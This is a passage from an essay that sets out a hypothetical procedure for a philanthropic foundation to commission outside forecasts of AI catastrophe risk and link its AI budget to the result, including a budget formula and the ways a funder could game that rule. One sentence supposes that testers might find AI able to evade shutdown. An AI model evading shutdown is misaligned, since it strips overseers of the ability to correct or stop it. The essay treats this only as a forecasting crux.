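Suppose a foundation wants an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe before it sets its five-year AI budget. The design below is hypothetical, but it uses the most practical of these proposals.

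1. Seven outsiders write the questions. The foundation names two and a group of its established critics names two. Those four choose the rest from fields such as insurance and engineering safety. Staff may suggest questions, and the panel publishes every suggestion. It must ask how large the risk is and how much of it the foundation's programme would remove.
2. The foundation and the panel agree on a pool of 60 reviewers before anyone writes a question. Half have had no money from the foundation in the past five years. The panel draws six names at random from each half. (If it drew twelve from the whole pool, one half would get nine or more places about one time in ten.)
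3. An outside forecasting group collects the estimates and combines them by a method that the panel has already fixed. The twelve reviewers then publish their criticisms under their own names.
4. The group publishes the results on a set date, whatever they are. The foundation sees them a week early and can ask only for factual corrections, which the group also publishes.
5. Before the work starts, the foundation publishes the rule that will turn the estimate into a budget.

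A simple rule would be

annual AI budget = $200 million + $80 million × (risk in percentage points), up to $1 billion

| Estimated risk | Annual budget | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (the sceptics' median) | $210 million | $1.05 billion |
| 2.2% (the median of all 22 participants) | $376 million | $1.9 billion |
| 5% | $600 million | $3 billion |
| 12% (the mean of all 22 participants) | $1 billion | $5 billion |

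The budget rises gradually with the estimated risk because a sudden jump would create a strong temptation to push the estimate past the threshold. If the budget jumped from $200 million to $600 million at a risk of 2%, moving the estimate from 1.9% to 2.1% would add $400 million a year. Under the gradual rule, the same change adds $16 million.

The second question matters as much as the first. If the outsiders think the programme would remove only half as much of the risk as staff assumed, the foundation halves the part of the annual budget above $200 million. At a risk of 5%, this reduces the budget from $600 million to $400 million.

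Five years is a long time in AI, so the forecasters also say in advance how the answer to a crux would change their estimate. Suppose they estimate the risk at 5% and see a 25% chance that independent testers will find AI able to evade shutdown within two years. They would raise their estimate to 8% if the testers found this and lower it to 4% if they didn't, which is consistent with the current estimate because 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 4% = 5%. The annual budget would change to $840 million in the first case or $520 million in the second, without another debate about what the result meant.

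None of this would cost much compared with the grants. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration spent 1,221 hours on it, if each worked their group's median hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost about $244,000, and five times as much would be 0.04% of a $3 billion budget. The delay matters more, but the foundation could keep making grants at its old rate during the exercise, which might take about eight months.

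### How a funder could still game it

The averaging method is the most valuable thing to manipulate. With the 22 estimates from the adversarial collaboration, using the mean instead of the median would add $624 million a year to the budget. Fixing the method in advance doesn't fully prevent manipulation, because anyone who knows the field can guess that a few very worried people will raise the mean. The group should publish the results under several methods so readers can see how much they depend on the choice.

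The foundation could also time the forecast to get the estimate it wants. An estimate collected just after a frightening incident will probably be higher than one collected just after governments agree on new safety rules. The foundation can prevent this by announcing the date a year ahead. It should also pay for two rounds at once, because otherwise it could decline to repeat a round that produced an unwelcome estimate. Coefficient Giving's closure of its Forecasting Fund shows that support for forecasting can end quickly, whatever the reason.

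Reviewers with no past grants may still hope for future ones. The foundation could promise not to fund anyone in the pool for three years, but many of the best-informed people would then refuse to join. A shorter ban for the twelve who are chosen might be a reasonable compromise.

The budget rule can leave the forecast with little effect on the budget. If the foundation started at $900 million and added $10 million for each percentage point of risk, the budget would be $910 million at 1% and $1 billion at 10%. A reader can detect this by comparing the budgets at a low and a high estimate. Under the original rule, those budgets are $280 million and $1 billion.

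Money that moves outside the rule is harder to detect. Coefficient Giving's staff advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions of dollars to give. A foundation in that position could obey its formula by cutting its own AI budget by $200 million, then recommend the grants it dropped to the donors it advises. The rule would have to cover grants that staff recommend to other donors as well as the foundation's own, and outsiders would need a list of those recommendations to check compliance.
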